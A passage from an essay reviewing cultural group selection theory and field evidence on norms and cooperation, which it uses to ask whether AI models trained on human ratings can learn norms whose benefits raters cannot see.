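In the middle row, cooperation becomes rarer in both groups but more common overall. The first term of the equation is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, because each group is 0.3 away from the average in both its share of cooperators and its growth. The second term is 1.5 × (−0.05) = −0.075, because the share of cooperators falls by five percentage points in each group. The sum is 0.015, and dividing it by the average growth of 1.5 gives an overall rise of one percentage point. If the share in each group falls by ten points instead, the second term becomes −0.15 and the overall share drops by four points. The two terms cancel when the fall is six points.

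Even the rise in the middle row cannot last. If each group keeps losing five percentage points per period, the first group will fall to 50% after six periods, and the overall share will be lower still, however fast that group grows. For cooperation to survive in the long run, either something has to stop the decline inside groups or new cooperative groups have to keep forming.

### Why customs can survive migration

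Migration weakens selection between groups because it erases the differences that this selection depends on. Henrich imagines two groups, one all altruists and the other all egoists, that exchange 5% of their members each generation. The gap between their shares of altruists then shrinks by a tenth per generation. The variance between the groups depends on the square of that gap, so more than half of it disappears within four generations. After about 40 generations, practically all the variation is within the groups.

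Geneticists use the symbol $F_{ST}$ for the share of all variation that lies between groups. Let $b$ be how much faster a group of cooperators grows than a group without any, and $c$ how much worse a cooperator does than a free rider in the same group. If nothing else changes people's behaviour, the Price equation becomes

$$\bar w\,\Delta\bar p=b\,V_{\text{between}}-c\,V_{\text{within}}$$

and cooperation spreads when

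$$\frac{b}{c}>\frac{1-F_{ST}}{F_{ST}}$$

The two groups in the table differ much more than real neighbours do. Their $F_{ST}$ is 0.36, so the benefit only has to be about 1.8 times the cost. Adrian Bell, Peter Richerson and Richard McElreath (2009) compared neighbouring countries, using answers to the World Values Survey to measure cultural differences. Discover's *Unitary mindfulness in collective action* reports that the countries differed far more in culture than in genes. By its figures, the benefit would have to be about 14 times the cost for a cultural trait and more than 300 times for a genetic one.

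These figures make the cultural version of group selection much more plausible than the genetic version, though the required benefit, 14 times the cost, is still high. They are also based on answers about values in general, which may vary more or less than norms of cooperation do. *Why cultural distance can promote or impede group-beneficial outcomes* (2024) points out that $F_{ST}$ matters in models where the effects of cooperation simply add up, and that researchers need a better understanding of what it means in real situations. Customs may also change gradually with distance, in which case two samples taken far apart will look like separate groups even if there is no boundary between them.

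Groups can stay culturally different even when migration makes them genetically similar, because immigrants keep their genes but can change their habits. Henrich proposes four mechanisms that lead immigrants or their children to adopt local habits. One is conformist transmission, a tendency to copy whatever most people do. If 70% of a village follows a custom, a conformist newcomer has a more than 70% chance of adopting it. People may also copy successful individuals who resemble them in speech or dress, and they may punish those who break local norms. Finally, they may want to match the majority in public even when they privately disagree, which Henrich calls normative conformity. Henrich thinks punishment and normative conformity probably arose later, as products of selection among groups, and so cannot have started it.

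### How punishment can hold almost any rule in place

Punishment can stop cooperation from declining inside a group, but it can sustain other behaviour too. In the four-player public-goods game described earlier, contributing all 20 tokens leaves a player 12 tokens poorer. A player who expects to lose more than 12 tokens to punishment for keeping them is better off contributing. The same punishment would enforce a rule that everyone must throw 12 tokens into a river. Players finish with 32 tokens each if everyone contributes, 20 if there is no rule, and 8 under the river rule. All three arrangements are stable, since no player gains by being the first to behave differently. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* (Smith, 2020) quotes Boyd and Richerson's general point about an enforced behaviour *X*: "It is irrelevant whether *X* benefits the group or is socially destructive."

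Selection between groups can then act on these lasting differences. Groups with 32 tokens per head can outgrow the others, and poorer groups may copy them, without any contributor making a sacrifice. Theorists call this equilibrium selection because it favours some stable arrangements over others. But the river rule can last indefinitely if no better-organized group comes along.

All this assumes that someone does the punishing, but Henrich and Boyd (2001) point out that costly punishment invites second-order free riding. Boyd and Richerson's 1992 model solved this problem by having punishers also punish anyone who failed to punish. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* says this assumption led them to conclude that punishment can stabilize anything. The paper calls the assumption questionable for real people and notes that Boyd and Richerson had already found a good deal of cooperation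 in a model without it.

Henrich calls an endless chain of punishment a mathematical trick and offers a way to cut it short. Suppose nearly everyone contributes and punishes, people slip up one time in 20, and punishing costs five tokens. A member who never punishes free riders saves an average of 5 × 1/20 = 0.25 tokens each time someone else has a chance to break the rule. A member who punishes free riders, but never punishes people for failing to punish, saves only 5 × 1/400 = 0.0125 tokens, because one person must free ride and another must fail to punish it. The saving becomes 20 times smaller with each further level. At some level even a weak habit of copying the majority will outweigh the saving, and punishment at that level is stable. Punishing at the level below is then worth the cost, since anyone who fails to do it faces punishment, and the same reasoning applies at each lower level,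 down to contributing itself.

The chain is finite, but people still have to notice who failed to punish whom. Another suggestion is that people enforce norms simply because they care about them. Chudek and Henrich use the term "norm psychology" for the mental mechanisms and motives that let people learn and deal with their community's norms. Someone with this psychology might punish a breach of the river rule as readily as a failure to contribute.

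Kido and Takezawa (2024), in *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity*, simulated how a psychology for following norms could evolve. Agents belonged to groups of 16, and in each of 40 rounds they could contribute, punish, do both or do neither. Each agent inherited one trait that set how much weight it gave to the group's official values and another that set how much it gave to matching what others did. More cooperative groups left more copies of themselves, agents with higher payoffs left more offspring, and half of each group moved to other groups every generation.

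Agents evolved to give weight to official values when those values encouraged punishment. More than 80% of agents then contributed, and between 30% and 50% punished. When the values strongly praised contributing, cooperation tended not to evolve, and in one such setting only about 3% of agents contributed. The tendency to match others did not evolve from scratch in the model. But if agents already had some of it, as they might if copying the majority had helped them find food, a second type of cooperative society became possible, one based more on conformity than on punishment. Kido and Takezawa supplied the official values themselves, so their model concerns why people might come to care about norms, not where the norms come from.

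### Three versions of the theory

Smith distinguishes three theories that go by the name of cultural group selection. They disagree about whether people lose anything by keeping a norm.

| Version | What maintains the norm | What it costs the person who keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Maladaptive | People copy the majority, or prestigious people, whether or not it pays | They would be better off breaking the norm |
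| Normative | Others reward compliance and punish breaches | Nothing overall, because a breach would cost more |
| Mechanism-neutral | Competition between groups, by whatever psychological means | They do worse than free riders in their own group but may gain from the group's success |

Smith takes an example of the maladaptive version from Richerson and Boyd. Members of a religious group help one another, while members of a non-religious group help nobody. Migrants conform to the local way of life. A religious person who gave up religion while still accepting help would have more surviving children, but conformity keeps most members religious, and their group outcompetes the other. Copying the majority usually benefits the individual, but here it benefits the group instead.

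In the normative version, self-interest is enough to make people follow the norm. Smith observes that supporters of the theory have moved toward this view, and quotes Boyd saying that the theory is not about how behaviour that is costly to individuals evolves. Other writers still regard punishing as a sacrifice.

In the mechanism-neutral version, a norm can leave the people who follow it worse off than their partners but better off than if they had held back. Suppose two people are paired, and one gives up 1 unit to produce a benefit of 3 units that they share equally. The contributor ends up 0.5 units better off than if neither had contributed, while the partner gains 1.5. Smith expects that burdensome institutions of this kind would become simpler and less burdensome if groups stopped competing. In the other two versions, conformity or punishment keeps a norm stable inside the group, so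 the norm doesn't need constant competition to survive.

### Do people really copy the majority?

The maladaptive version depends on people copying cooperative behaviour even when it does not benefit them, and the evidence that they do so is weak. Smith reports that in economic games people use information about others flexibly, mostly to increase their own earnings. They do respond to how many others cooperate, but the theory requires this response to ignore payoffs and make groups more uniform, and it does neither. Raihani and Bshary (2015), in *Why humans might help strangers*, add that in some evolutionary models nonconformists outcompete conformists, and in others conformity makes it harder for helping to evolve because it protects whatever behaviour is already common, which can be selfishness.

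Henrich reads the experiments differently, citing studies in which people imitated more as a task became harder and the stakes rose. In one study of a shared resource, people imitated others just as much when their own interest conflicted with the group's as when the two coincided. Henrich also argues that people who tend to conform could not easily make an exception for cooperation. To recognize when cooperating is against their interest, they would have to know how much they would gain from each alternative, and anyone who knew that could work out the best choice without copying.

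This argument is good when payoffs are hard to see. It works less well for a public-goods experiment whose instructions state the rules, and most of the evidence against conformity comes from experiments. But the normative version needs only a little conformity. Henrich accepts that conformity is probably too weak to sustain costly cooperation by itself, and uses it only to stabilize punishment, where the temptation to deviate is far smaller.

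Copying successful people is a more serious difficulty, because there is better evidence that people do it. Copying between groups helps cooperation, because someone who earns 20 tokens in a group where nobody contributes may copy people in a cooperative group who earn 32. But copying within a group hurts cooperation, because the free rider earns the most. Smith describes experiments in which players who could learn from each other copied the highest earners, who were the most selfish, and cooperation often fell.

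Punishment can reverse this, but it may have to be harsher than the usual account suggests. In the earlier example, punishment cut the free rider's 44 tokens to 29, which was enough to deter a free rider who calculates. But a bystander who copies whoever is doing best would still copy the free rider, because no contributor got more than 24. To prevent that, the group would have to take away more than 20 tokens, leaving the free rider with less than the most successful contributor.

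The normative version predicts that people will punish breaches simply because they are breaches, but in the experiments Smith reviews, people punished selectively, when punishing was likely to make others cooperate with them later.

### The dispute over kin selection

Some biologists object that group selection is only another description of kin selection, the process that William Hamilton analysed in the 1960s. Hamilton's rule states that a helpful trait spreads when

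$$rB>C$$

where $C$ is the cost to the helper, $B$ is the benefit to those helped, and $r$ measures how much more likely they are than average to share the trait. Relatives share genes, so $r$ is high in families. People who learn from the same neighbours share customs, so a cultural $r$ can be high among people who are not related at all.

Henrich agrees that one description can often be translated into the other, and gives the example of tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then repeating whatever the partner did last. Biologists usually explain its success by the advantage to the individual. It can also be explained by comparing selection within and between pairs. Tit-for-tat players never score higher than their partners, so selection within pairs always works against the strategy, but it spreads because pairs of tit-for-tat players score well together. In Henrich's example,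 the effect between pairs is $0.167m$, where $m$ is the number of rounds, and the effect within pairs is −0.33, so tit-for-tat spreads when partners play more than two rounds.

Theorists disagree about whether such a translation is always possible. Smith explains that it is straightforward when the costs and benefits of cooperating do not depend on what the partner does. When they do, some theorists find the translated terms meaningless, while others argue that the mathematics still holds. The dispute matters little here, because both descriptions predict the same change in how common a trait is. It does show why the word "altruism" can mislead readers of this literature. The contributor in the pair above is an altruist by one definition, having done worse than the partner, but not by the other, having still made a profit of 0.5.

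Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, discuss a problem that remains however the process is described. If I help a neighbour who shares my trait, and who then prospers at the expense of other neighbours who share it, the trait gains little or nothing. They note that a similar effect between groups makes costly cooperation harder to evolve but not impossible.

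### Following a practice without knowing why it works

Henrich and Boyd believe that much useful culture accumulates without anyone understanding it. *The Cultural Evolution of Human Nature*, a review of Boyd's book *A Different Kind of Animal*, attributes to Boyd the view that people become better adapted mainly through blind imitation rather than by thinking harder about their problems.

Henrich's best-known example, from the later book *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), is bitter manioc, a root crop that releases cyanide. Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots, and leave parts of them to stand for days before cooking. Boiling alone would remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate sickness, but a family that only boiled its manioc could slowly poison itself over the years. A cook who dropped the extra steps would save a lot of work and notice nothing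 wrong. On Henrich's account, the women are safe because they follow their mothers' practice rather than their own judgment about which steps matter.

Such cases are easy to overinterpret. A cook who knows nothing about cyanide may still know that careless preparation makes people ill, and so understand what the practice is for without knowing how it works. Smith also doubts that people adopt norms without question, and argues that they constantly evaluate, dispute and reshape them, usually with their own interests in mind. Raihani and Bshary cite strong evidence that people consider whether imitation will benefit them. These findings are evidence against blind imitation as a general rule, but they apply less to manioc, where the harm takes years to appear and a sensible person has little choice but to copy.

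The manioc case also differs from a norm of contributing or punishing because the benefit goes to each person who eats the food, as when people cook maize with ash. This benefit is therefore not a group-level function.

### Support for the first two premises

The first premise was that some norms have benefits that can't be seen in any single act of following them. Cultural group selection explains how such norms could arise without a designer, and why their benefits would be visible when groups are compared. In the earlier example, one group makes its members contribute tokens and the other makes them throw tokens into the river. Someone who watched only the punishments would see members of both groups give up some tokens to take a larger number from a rule-breaker. Comparing the groups would show that the first has 32 tokens per person and the second has 8.

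The example also shows that the theory proves little about any particular norm. If punishment can stabilize almost anything, a norm's being kept and enforced is not evidence that it benefits the people who follow it. Competition between groups would have to eliminate the useless and harmful norms, and by Henrich's estimates even the fastest form of it takes decades. A norm that is only a few years old, such as one about how to behave online, has hardly been subject to that competition. "Success" can also mean only that the norm spread. Smith gives the example of competing businesses, where a successful firm's practices may spread without its employees having more children than other firms' employees.

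The second premise was that people often don't know about these benefits or don't weigh them. Henrich points out in a footnote that a person who joins a group where everyone does A has no way to find out what would happen if people did B. If A is contributing to a common fund, everyone gets the same payoff, and the situation looks just like a harmless convention. This ignorance comes from never having seen the alternative, and doesn't require blind imitation or any other special psychology. Someone who rates answers one at a time is usually in the same position.

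How much further the theory supports the second premise depends on the version. The maladaptive version depends on ignorance, because people who understood their own payoffs would stop cooperating, but the evidence for its psychology is the weakest. In the normative version, people may understand what a norm is for and still follow it mainly to avoid punishment. And if people do have a norm psychology, raters would mark down breaches simply because they are breaches, so their ratings could still reflect a norm whose purpose they didn't know.

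## Whether norms really serve groups, and whether that is a reason to keep them

Cultural group selection could have produced norms that benefit groups in ways nobody planned. Whether it did is a historical question, and to answer it researchers need competing groups with different customs and some sign that the customs affected which groups did well. They have looked for these among farmers in New Guinea, herders in Kenya and lobster fishermen in Maine.

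### Clans, herders and lobster gangs

Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995), in *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?*, used ethnographers' records to estimate how often groups in New Guinea went extinct. According to Turchin's summary in *The New Guinea Puzzle*, between 1.6% and 31.3% of clans went extinct in each 25-year generation, depending on the people, with a median of 16.7%. Among the Mae Enga, where war killed about 35% of the men, the rate was 18%. Clans usually went extinct by scattering after they lost a war, rather than because everyone died, and most of their members joined other clans where they had relatives.

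A rough calculation shows how such rates lead to the 500 to 1,000 years mentioned earlier. Suppose a custom fully protects clans from extinction, and the surviving clans fill the empty land in proportion to their numbers. At the median rate, the ratio of clans with the custom to clans without it grows by 20% per generation. The custom takes 24 generations, or 600 years, to spread from 10% of clans to 90%. If it only halves the risk of extinction, this takes about 1,150 years.

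Turchin points out that all this happened between clans, which are small parts of much larger peoples. New Guinea has more than 1,000 languages, which suggests that whole cultures rarely replaced each other. If neighbouring clans had much the same customs, one clan's victory over another would have changed those customs little.

Evidence from Kenya suggests that clans of the same people have much the same customs. For *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, Handley and Mathew (2020) interviewed 759 people from nine clans of four herding peoples, the Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana. These peoples compete for pasture and water and sometimes raid each other's cattle. Answers to questions about 49 norms gave an $F_{ST}$ (the share of variation that lies between groups) of 0.087 to 0.215 for pairs of peoples, but at most 0.058 for pairs of clans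 within a people or pairs of Turkana territories. By the condition given earlier, a costly norm could spread through competition between peoples if its benefit were about 4 to 10 times its cost, whereas competition between clans would require a benefit at least 16 times the cost.

Handley and Mathew tested whether cooperation follows these cultural boundaries, as it should if competition between cultural groups shaped the norms. Participants heard 16 short stories in which one person could help or harm another. One story was about sharing relief food with a hungry woman, and another was about trusting a stranger to sell a cow in town and bring back the money. The more the two characters' groups differed in culture, the less often participants thought the first character should cooperate. When cultural $F_{ST}$ rose from 0.05 to 0.15, the predicted chance that a participant would favor cooperation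 fell by nearly half.

The pattern fits the theory, but it has other possible explanations. Cultural difference and geographic distance had a correlation of 0.93, so their effects are hard to separate. Handley and Mathew answer that differences in norms about raiding predicted cooperation best and were less closely correlated with distance (0.63). But raiding norms may reflect which neighbours a people has been fighting, and a long peace could make two peoples both more alike and more helpful to each other.

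The Rendille were an exception. They were more willing to help the Samburu than to help the other Rendille clan, although the two Rendille clans are closer in culture. The Rendille are few and militarily weak, and depend on the Samburu's friendship. Handley and Mathew suggest that elders may have chosen this policy through deliberation.

In Maine, a lobster fisherman needs a licence from the state and, in practice, acceptance by a "harbor gang". Each gang is a group of roughly 8 to 50 boats that defends its own stretch of sea. Gangs first warn intruders and then destroy their traps, which is illegal and invites revenge. Waring and Acheson (2017), in *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine*, argue that this behaviour spread because gangs that practised it did better. For example, around 1960, fishermen from upper Muscongus Bay began setting traps at the mouth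 of the bay, on grounds that two other harbours defended. Both sides cut each other's lines for years, and the upper-bay fishermen won a share of those grounds.

The Muscongus case shows that one group can gain at another's expense, but the evidence that the winning tactics then spread is weaker. Waring and Acheson found no direct evidence that gangs imitated each other, though they think it extremely likely. Much of their case rests on a checklist of features that group selection should favour, such as clear boundaries, punishment of cheats and procedures for settling disputes. But fishermen designing a sensible system together would have chosen most of the same features. Something like this did happen later, in the 1970s, when four islands set their own limits on traps per fisherman because the state legislature had repeatedly failed to agree on a limit.

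Handley and Mathew consider a study of business firms the most direct support for the theory before their own work. The study found that cooperation within firms increased when competition between them increased. This is closer to a causal test than any of the evidence from New Guinea, Kenya or Maine. But managers and workers generally know that they have competitors, so the result is weak evidence about norms whose benefits nobody recognizes.

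### Rules that people make on purpose

After a Cheyenne man borrowed another man's horse without asking, the chiefs settled the quarrel and announced a new rule against borrowing horses without permission. Anyone who tried to keep a borrowed horse would be whipped. Singh, Wrangham and Glowacki (2017) collected many cases like this in *Self-Interest and the Design of Rules*. They argue that people can generally tell how others' behaviour affects them, prefer behaviour that benefits them, and use what power they have to enforce it. They predict that people will agree on rules that benefit all of them where power is roughly equal, and that rules will favour the strong elsewhere.

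The fishermen of Alanya, in Turkey, had roughly equal power. In the 1970s their waters were overfished, and they fought over the best spots. After about ten years of trial and error, they settled on a system that assigns fishing spots at random and rotates the boats among them. As Smith points out, they did this without copying a more successful village or competing with one.

Rules depend on who holds power. Among the Aranda of Australia, food taboos reserved the best foods for older people, especially older men. On eighteenth-century merchant ships, the law let captains use force, and the rules favoured them. Pirates, who owned their ships jointly and had no law to back up a captain, adopted more democratic rules and shared the proceeds. Singh and colleagues argue that this pattern is hard to explain by cultural group selection.

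The cases show that people often make rules deliberately, but they do not show how often, because a chief's announcement is more likely to be recorded than a custom that changed slightly in each generation and has no date or author. People may also know what they want without knowing how to get it. Supporters of cultural group selection reply that people are usually bad at foreseeing the results of complex processes, and the Alanya case partly supports them. The fishermen there understood the problem from the start but needed ten years of trial and error to find a solution.

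Local conditions offer another explanation for differences in cooperation. In *Demography and ecology drive variation in cooperation across human populations* (2011), Shakti Lamba and Ruth Mace studied 16 villages of a single people, the Pahari Korwa of central India. Villagers played a public-goods game for money and also decided how much salt to take from a shared supply. The villages differed about as much as whole societies had in earlier studies. Part of the variation was correlated with factors such as people's age, village size and the number of adult sisters a person had in the village. Lamba and Mace concluded that researchers who had sampled one village per society could not separate the effects of culture from those of local circumstances.

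Even within one city, people differ in how readily they help strangers. Westlake, Coall and Grueter (2019), in *Educational attainment is associated with unconditional helping behaviour*, left 600 stray letters in 20 suburbs of Perth, Australia, half on pavements and half in the wrong letterboxes. People returned 302, and more came from areas where residents had more education and higher-status jobs. The area's wealth and crime rate made no clear difference. Schooling may be one of the ways people learn norms, so this result does not rule out culture. But it shows that "the norm of a society" can be a poor guide to what its members do.

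Smith describes a starker gap between norm and conduct among the Mukogodo of Kenya, who say that sons are preferable, probably because their higher-status neighbours say so, but invest more in their daughters. This is a reason for caution about the Kenyan herders, since Handley and Mathew recorded what people said about stories and did not observe whom they helped. The same caution applies to raters, because a model trained on the judgments of Mukogodo parents might learn a preference for sons that the parents do not act on.

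### What a functional explanation has to show

The philosopher Jon Elster set out in *Explaining Technical Change* (1983) what it takes to explain a practice by its function for a group:

- the practice has a certain effect;
- the effect benefits the group;
- the people who keep up the practice do not intend this effect;
- the group does not recognize that the practice causes it;
- the effect keeps the practice going, through a chain of causes that runs through the group.

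Elster complained that social scientists often established the first two points and took the last for granted. The third and fourth matter most for the argument about AI. A rater could not report what a norm is for if nobody in the group knows. If people do know, they can choose to keep the norm for that reason, and their intentions are enough to explain why it persists.

Cultural group selection offers the kind of causal chain Elster asked for, since success lets a group expand or attract imitators, and its practices spread with it. Each field study covers only part of that chain. Soltis and colleagues estimated how quickly cultural group selection could work but did not follow any particular norm through the process. The Kenyan study found a pattern that cultural group selection might have produced. In Maine, a gang's success depended on how it behaved, but the fishermen knew why they were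 defending their grounds. None of the three studies shows a norm that meets all five conditions.

*Human cultures are primarily adaptive at the group level* lists further possibilities that a biologist would have to rule out for any trait. The trait may have been useful once but not now, it may be a by-product of something else useful, or it may have spread by chance without having any effect. Any of these can be true of a custom that looks purposeful.

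The psychologist Steven Pinker objects to the whole approach in *The False Allure of Group Selection* (2012). Natural selection in the strict sense works on things that copy themselves with random errors, and success means leaving more copies. When historians call a society successful, they usually mean that it became large, powerful or long-lived. Leaders and reformers also devised its new institutions to solve a problem, so the changes were not random. Pinker concludes that the language of selection adds nothing to ordinary history.

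In *Cultural group selection plays an essential role in explaining human cooperation*, Richerson, Baldini and colleagues (2016) answer objections of this kind. They measure success by how common a cultural trait becomes, and a trait can spread without anyone having more children. They also cite evidence that people inherit institutions much as they inherit languages. In one study of peoples who speak Tupi languages, several domains of culture changed fewer than five times in 10,000 years. They accept that foresight speeds up cultural change. This is a good reply to the claim that culture cannot evolve by selection, but a weaker one to the claim that selection explains little. Richerson and colleagues concede that few studies have measured how strong the process is.

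Some of the commentaries on their article raise problems for particular norms. Santana and colleagues observe that a less successful group usually adopts only some of a successful group's traits, and that selection between groups may not explain which ones. Acedo-Carmona and Gomila did fieldwork in northern Ghana and in Oaxaca, Mexico, where many peoples live side by side. They found that people cooperated mainly within small circles of trust that had grown out of past favours, not equally with every member of their cultural group.

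Deliberate design and selection between groups can also work together, when a rule designed for one purpose spreads because of a different effect. The statesman Shang Yang reformed the Chinese state of Qin to weaken its slave-owning aristocracy and strengthen a rising class of landlords. According to Singh and colleagues, the reforms also let Qin mobilize resources on an unprecedented scale, and it then conquered its neighbours and founded the first Chinese empire. The rules therefore spread through conquest, although they were introduced out of self-interest.

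### Can raters see the point of a designed rule?

If people make most of their rules knowingly, raters can often say what a norm is for, which weakens the second premise of the argument about AI. A fisherman from Alanya who saw a model advise someone to take another boat's fishing spot would mark the answer down and could explain why.

But a rule spreads more easily than knowledge of its purpose. The fishermen who spent ten years on the system understood it better than their grandchildren will, and a paid rater in another country has probably never heard of it. In *The emergence of locally adaptive institutions*, Glowacki describes East African herders who build institutions to suit the challenges of their own surroundings. The better a rule suits one place, the less likely a rater from elsewhere is to know it. Richerson and colleagues add that even insiders may understand only part of an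 institution, because knowledge of its rules is divided among specialists.

The first premise doesn't depend on where norms come from. In the reference letter example, each applicant is 10 points better off when every letter is honest than when every letter is inflated, whether honesty became the custom through selection, a committee or accident. Even if a committee wrote the rule, the benefit is no easier to see in a single letter. The dispute over cultural group selection therefore affects how many norms have unrecognized benefits, but not whether the benefit of a known norm can be invisible in a single case.

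If people designed a norm deliberately, that is also a reason to trust raters who reject it. Malagasy custom once forbade a son to bring a case against his father, whether the father was right or wrong. A young rater who marked down an answer upholding this rule might fully understand its purpose.

### Norms that harm people

The sixth premise, that it matters if a model fails to learn norms with group-level functions, is true only if those norms are worth having. The anthropologist Robert Edgerton argued in *Sick Societies* (1992) that many small societies have kept customs that damaged their members' health or happiness, and that scholars had been too quick to assume that a lasting custom must be useful. Smith replies that some of these customs, such as lethal warfare, female genital cutting and accusations of witchcraft, may have an adaptive basis. But "adaptive" here means that a custom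 helps its followers survive and reproduce, which would not be a reason to teach any of these three to a model.

Norms can also serve a group by harming outsiders. The Turkana have no central government, yet their cattle raids involve 315 men on average. Men beat and fine age-mates who show cowardice. Turkana raiders approved of men who stole animals from other peoples and condemned men who stole from other Turkana. These norms work very well within the group. Violence between Turkana accounts for only 1% of men's deaths, but raids between peoples account for 50%. Richerson and colleagues, who report these figures, acknowledge that cultural group selection is not utopian, since religions and other ideologies that unite a group sometimes breed hatred of outsiders.

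| Norm | Who gains | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating fishing spots in Alanya | Every boat, in the long run | Whoever would have taken the best spot |
| Destroying intruders' lobster traps in Maine | The gang | Fishermen from elsewhere |
| Punishing cowardice in Turkana raids | Turkana households | The people they raid, and the raiders who die |
| Reserving the best food for older men | Older men | Everyone else in the group |

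A model that failed to learn the first norm would do real damage in Alanya, whereas almost nobody would miss the last one. The two middle norms are harder to judge because they depend on whose welfare counts. A human member of a harbour gang belongs to only one gang, but a model that advises fishermen all along the coast serves every gang at once. If it learned each gang's norm perfectly, it would help them all destroy each other's traps. Raters from outside would probably mark down advice to cut someone's lines. Their feedback would take away something the gang values, but the coast as a whole might be better off.

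So the sixth premise holds for norms whose benefits to the group exceed the harm they do to everyone else. Evidence that a group has long kept a norm is not enough to show that it is one of these.

### The case for leaving old norms alone

If nobody can be sure what a norm does, one answer is to keep it until someone can show that it does no good. G. K. Chesterton gave the best-known argument for this in *The Thing* (1929). A reformer finds a fence across a road, sees no use for it and wants to remove it. A wiser reformer refuses to allow this until the first one can explain what the fence was for. Chesterton's point is that somebody must have had a reason for building it.

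This advice is sound for fences but works less well for customs, because on the theory of cultural group selection a custom may have begun by chance. Someone who searched for the reason behind the rule of throwing 12 tokens into a river, the example used earlier, would never find one. A rule against suing one's father did have a reason, which was to serve the father's interests. Whether to keep either rule should depend on its effect now.

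The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that rules can serve a group even if nobody designed them. He thought that groups with useful rules prospered, so the rules that survive are the result of many trials, including some that no living person remembers. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), he argued that people benefit from following rules whose importance they don't understand, and that reason can't replace these rules because nobody has all the knowledge they reflect. The argument is strongest where harm takes a long time to appear, as it does with poorly processed bitter manioc.

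How much trust a norm deserves then depends on how good the trials were. *Cultural Network Structure*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, lists four conditions for norms to stay healthy: enough variety among cultures, strong enough selection between them, slow enough drift within them, and a slowly changing environment. Old rules about storing food or sharing water in a dry country may meet all four. Rules about who may own land or speak in public are just as old, but the most powerful people often decided which versions survived. Singh and colleagues describe how southern US states borrowed segregation laws from each other after Reconstruction. A historian who knew only that the laws had spread among neighbouring states might have taken them for a success.

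Evidence also suggests that raters are least likely to overlook the norms with the strongest claim to protection. Smith cites a survey of 60 cultures which found that people nearly everywhere regard the same kinds of behaviour as moral, including helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours and being brave. Almost any rater already holds these norms. The presumption in favour of inherited norms matters most for local and puzzling customs, which range from life-saving to useless.

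A developer could presume in favor of a long-standing norm without always following it, by treating the norm as a reason to look for effects that raters cannot see. That reason should carry more weight if the possible harm would be slow or hard to reverse, and less if the people the norm burdens never had a say in it or if conditions have changed since it arose.

### When nobody can shame the one who keeps the norm

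Even a good norm may work differently when a model follows it. People follow norms among neighbours who can gossip about them, refuse to help them or throw them out. In Alanya, the fishing community dealt with violators in the coffee house. Singh and colleagues compare two Israeli farming settlements of similar size. In the first, members worked and ate together all day, and public opinion was enough to keep order. In the second, families mostly worked and ate in their own households, and the members had to set up a judicial committee. A language model is a more extreme case than the second settlement. Its users can complain or leave, but no neighbour can embarrass it, and a rebuke to one copy doesn't affect the others unless the developer collects it and retrains the model. Control then depends on the developer or the law, much as the second settlement depended on its committee.

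Some functions of norms do not depend on shame. Employers can trust reference letters if most letters are honest, whoever or whatever wrote them. If all 1,000 referees in the earlier example used a model that would not inflate letters, each of their applicants would avoid losing 10 points. Running the same model in many copies is then an advantage, because one decision by the developer protects the whole practice.

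However, referees can switch to a model that inflates. Each applicant whose referee switches gains 9.98 points, and the developer of the honest model loses a customer. Human referees are also tempted to inflate, but they may worry about getting a personal reputation for it. A model's reputation is shared by all its users, so it is also a public good, and no single user has much reason to protect it.

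Other norms work because people follow them conditionally. In the public-goods game with four players, someone who keeps all 20 tokens while the others contribute gets 44. If the others then stop contributing, the free rider gets only 20 in each later round. That totals 84 tokens over three rounds, compared with 96 if everyone had kept contributing. If the other three players were copies of a model that always contributes, the free rider would get 44 every time, or 132 over three rounds, and would have no reason to change. A model that learned only the visible part of the norm, contributing, would miss the conditionality that gives other people a reason to contribute. A developer could train a model to contribute conditionally, but raters would have to approve of answers in which it refuses to contribute.

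Punishing someone takes effort and risks retaliation, so people often leave it to others, which is known as second-order free riding. A model bears neither burden when it rebukes someone, so it could take over this enforcement. But when punishing is this easy, it can hold almost any rule in place, and going by Singh and colleagues' argument, the rules would probably come to suit whoever controls the punishment. With a widely used model, that would be the developer. People might also take a model's rebukes less seriously, because a hundred copies of one model express a single judgment, whereas a hundred disapproving neighbours may each refuse to help next winter.

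Norms that give people information about each other might not survive the change. Among the Awá, a village may learn from a man's carefully made arrows that he still cares about its rules. If a machine made the arrows just as well, the village would learn nothing about him from them.

Using one model everywhere could also weaken the process by which groups find better norms. Suppose that 15% of the variation in some norm lies between groups, and that people in all of them begin to take the same model's advice until only 5% does. Selection between groups would then favour a version of the norm that requires sacrifice only if its benefit were 19 times the sacrifice, up from about 6 times. Hayek thought that moral rules could improve only if individuals with strong enough reasons were able to break them and put up with their neighbours' disapproval. When a few people in a village do this, the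 others can see how the alternative turns out before everyone adopts it. If a model never breaks the rule, no such trial takes place, and if an update changes the rule in every copy at once, no group still follows the old one for comparison.

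## What public-goods and punishment experiments show about seeing a norm's value

Outside the laboratory, people rarely get to compare life with a norm to life without it. Experimenters can have people play a public-goods game with and without a way to punish free riders, ask which version they prefer, and ask again once they have some experience. Their answers bear on the second premise of the argument about AI, which is that people who keep a norm often don't know about its benefits or don't weigh them.

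### What punishers have in mind

The best-known experiments used the four-player game described earlier. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter 1999; journal publication 2000), 112 students in Zurich played blocks of ten rounds with and without punishment. Players saw what the others had given and could then pay to reduce someone's earnings by a tenth or more. In groups that stayed together, players contributed 38% of their tokens on average without punishment and 85% with it. When the experimenters reshuffled the groups after every round, the averages were 19% and 58%. The further a player fell below the group's standard, the more the others punished.

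Fehr and Gächter (2002), in *Altruistic punishment in humans*, made sure that none of their 240 participants met the same person twice. A punisher therefore had nothing to gain, because a reformed free rider would contribute to somebody else's group. Even so, 84% of participants punished at least once in six rounds, and about three quarters of punishments were by above-average contributors against below-average ones. About three quarters of players gave at least 15 of their 20 tokens in the last round with punishment, while about three quarters gave five or fewer in the last round without it.

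The participants also read about a group in which three people gave between 14 and 18 tokens and the fourth gave two. Nearly half rated their anger at the fourth person as 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale. People can feel this anger without knowing what punishment does for later groups. A rater who felt it would mark down an answer that recommends free riding. The result fits the second premise, but it also fits the objection that a rater can defend a norm without knowing its purpose.

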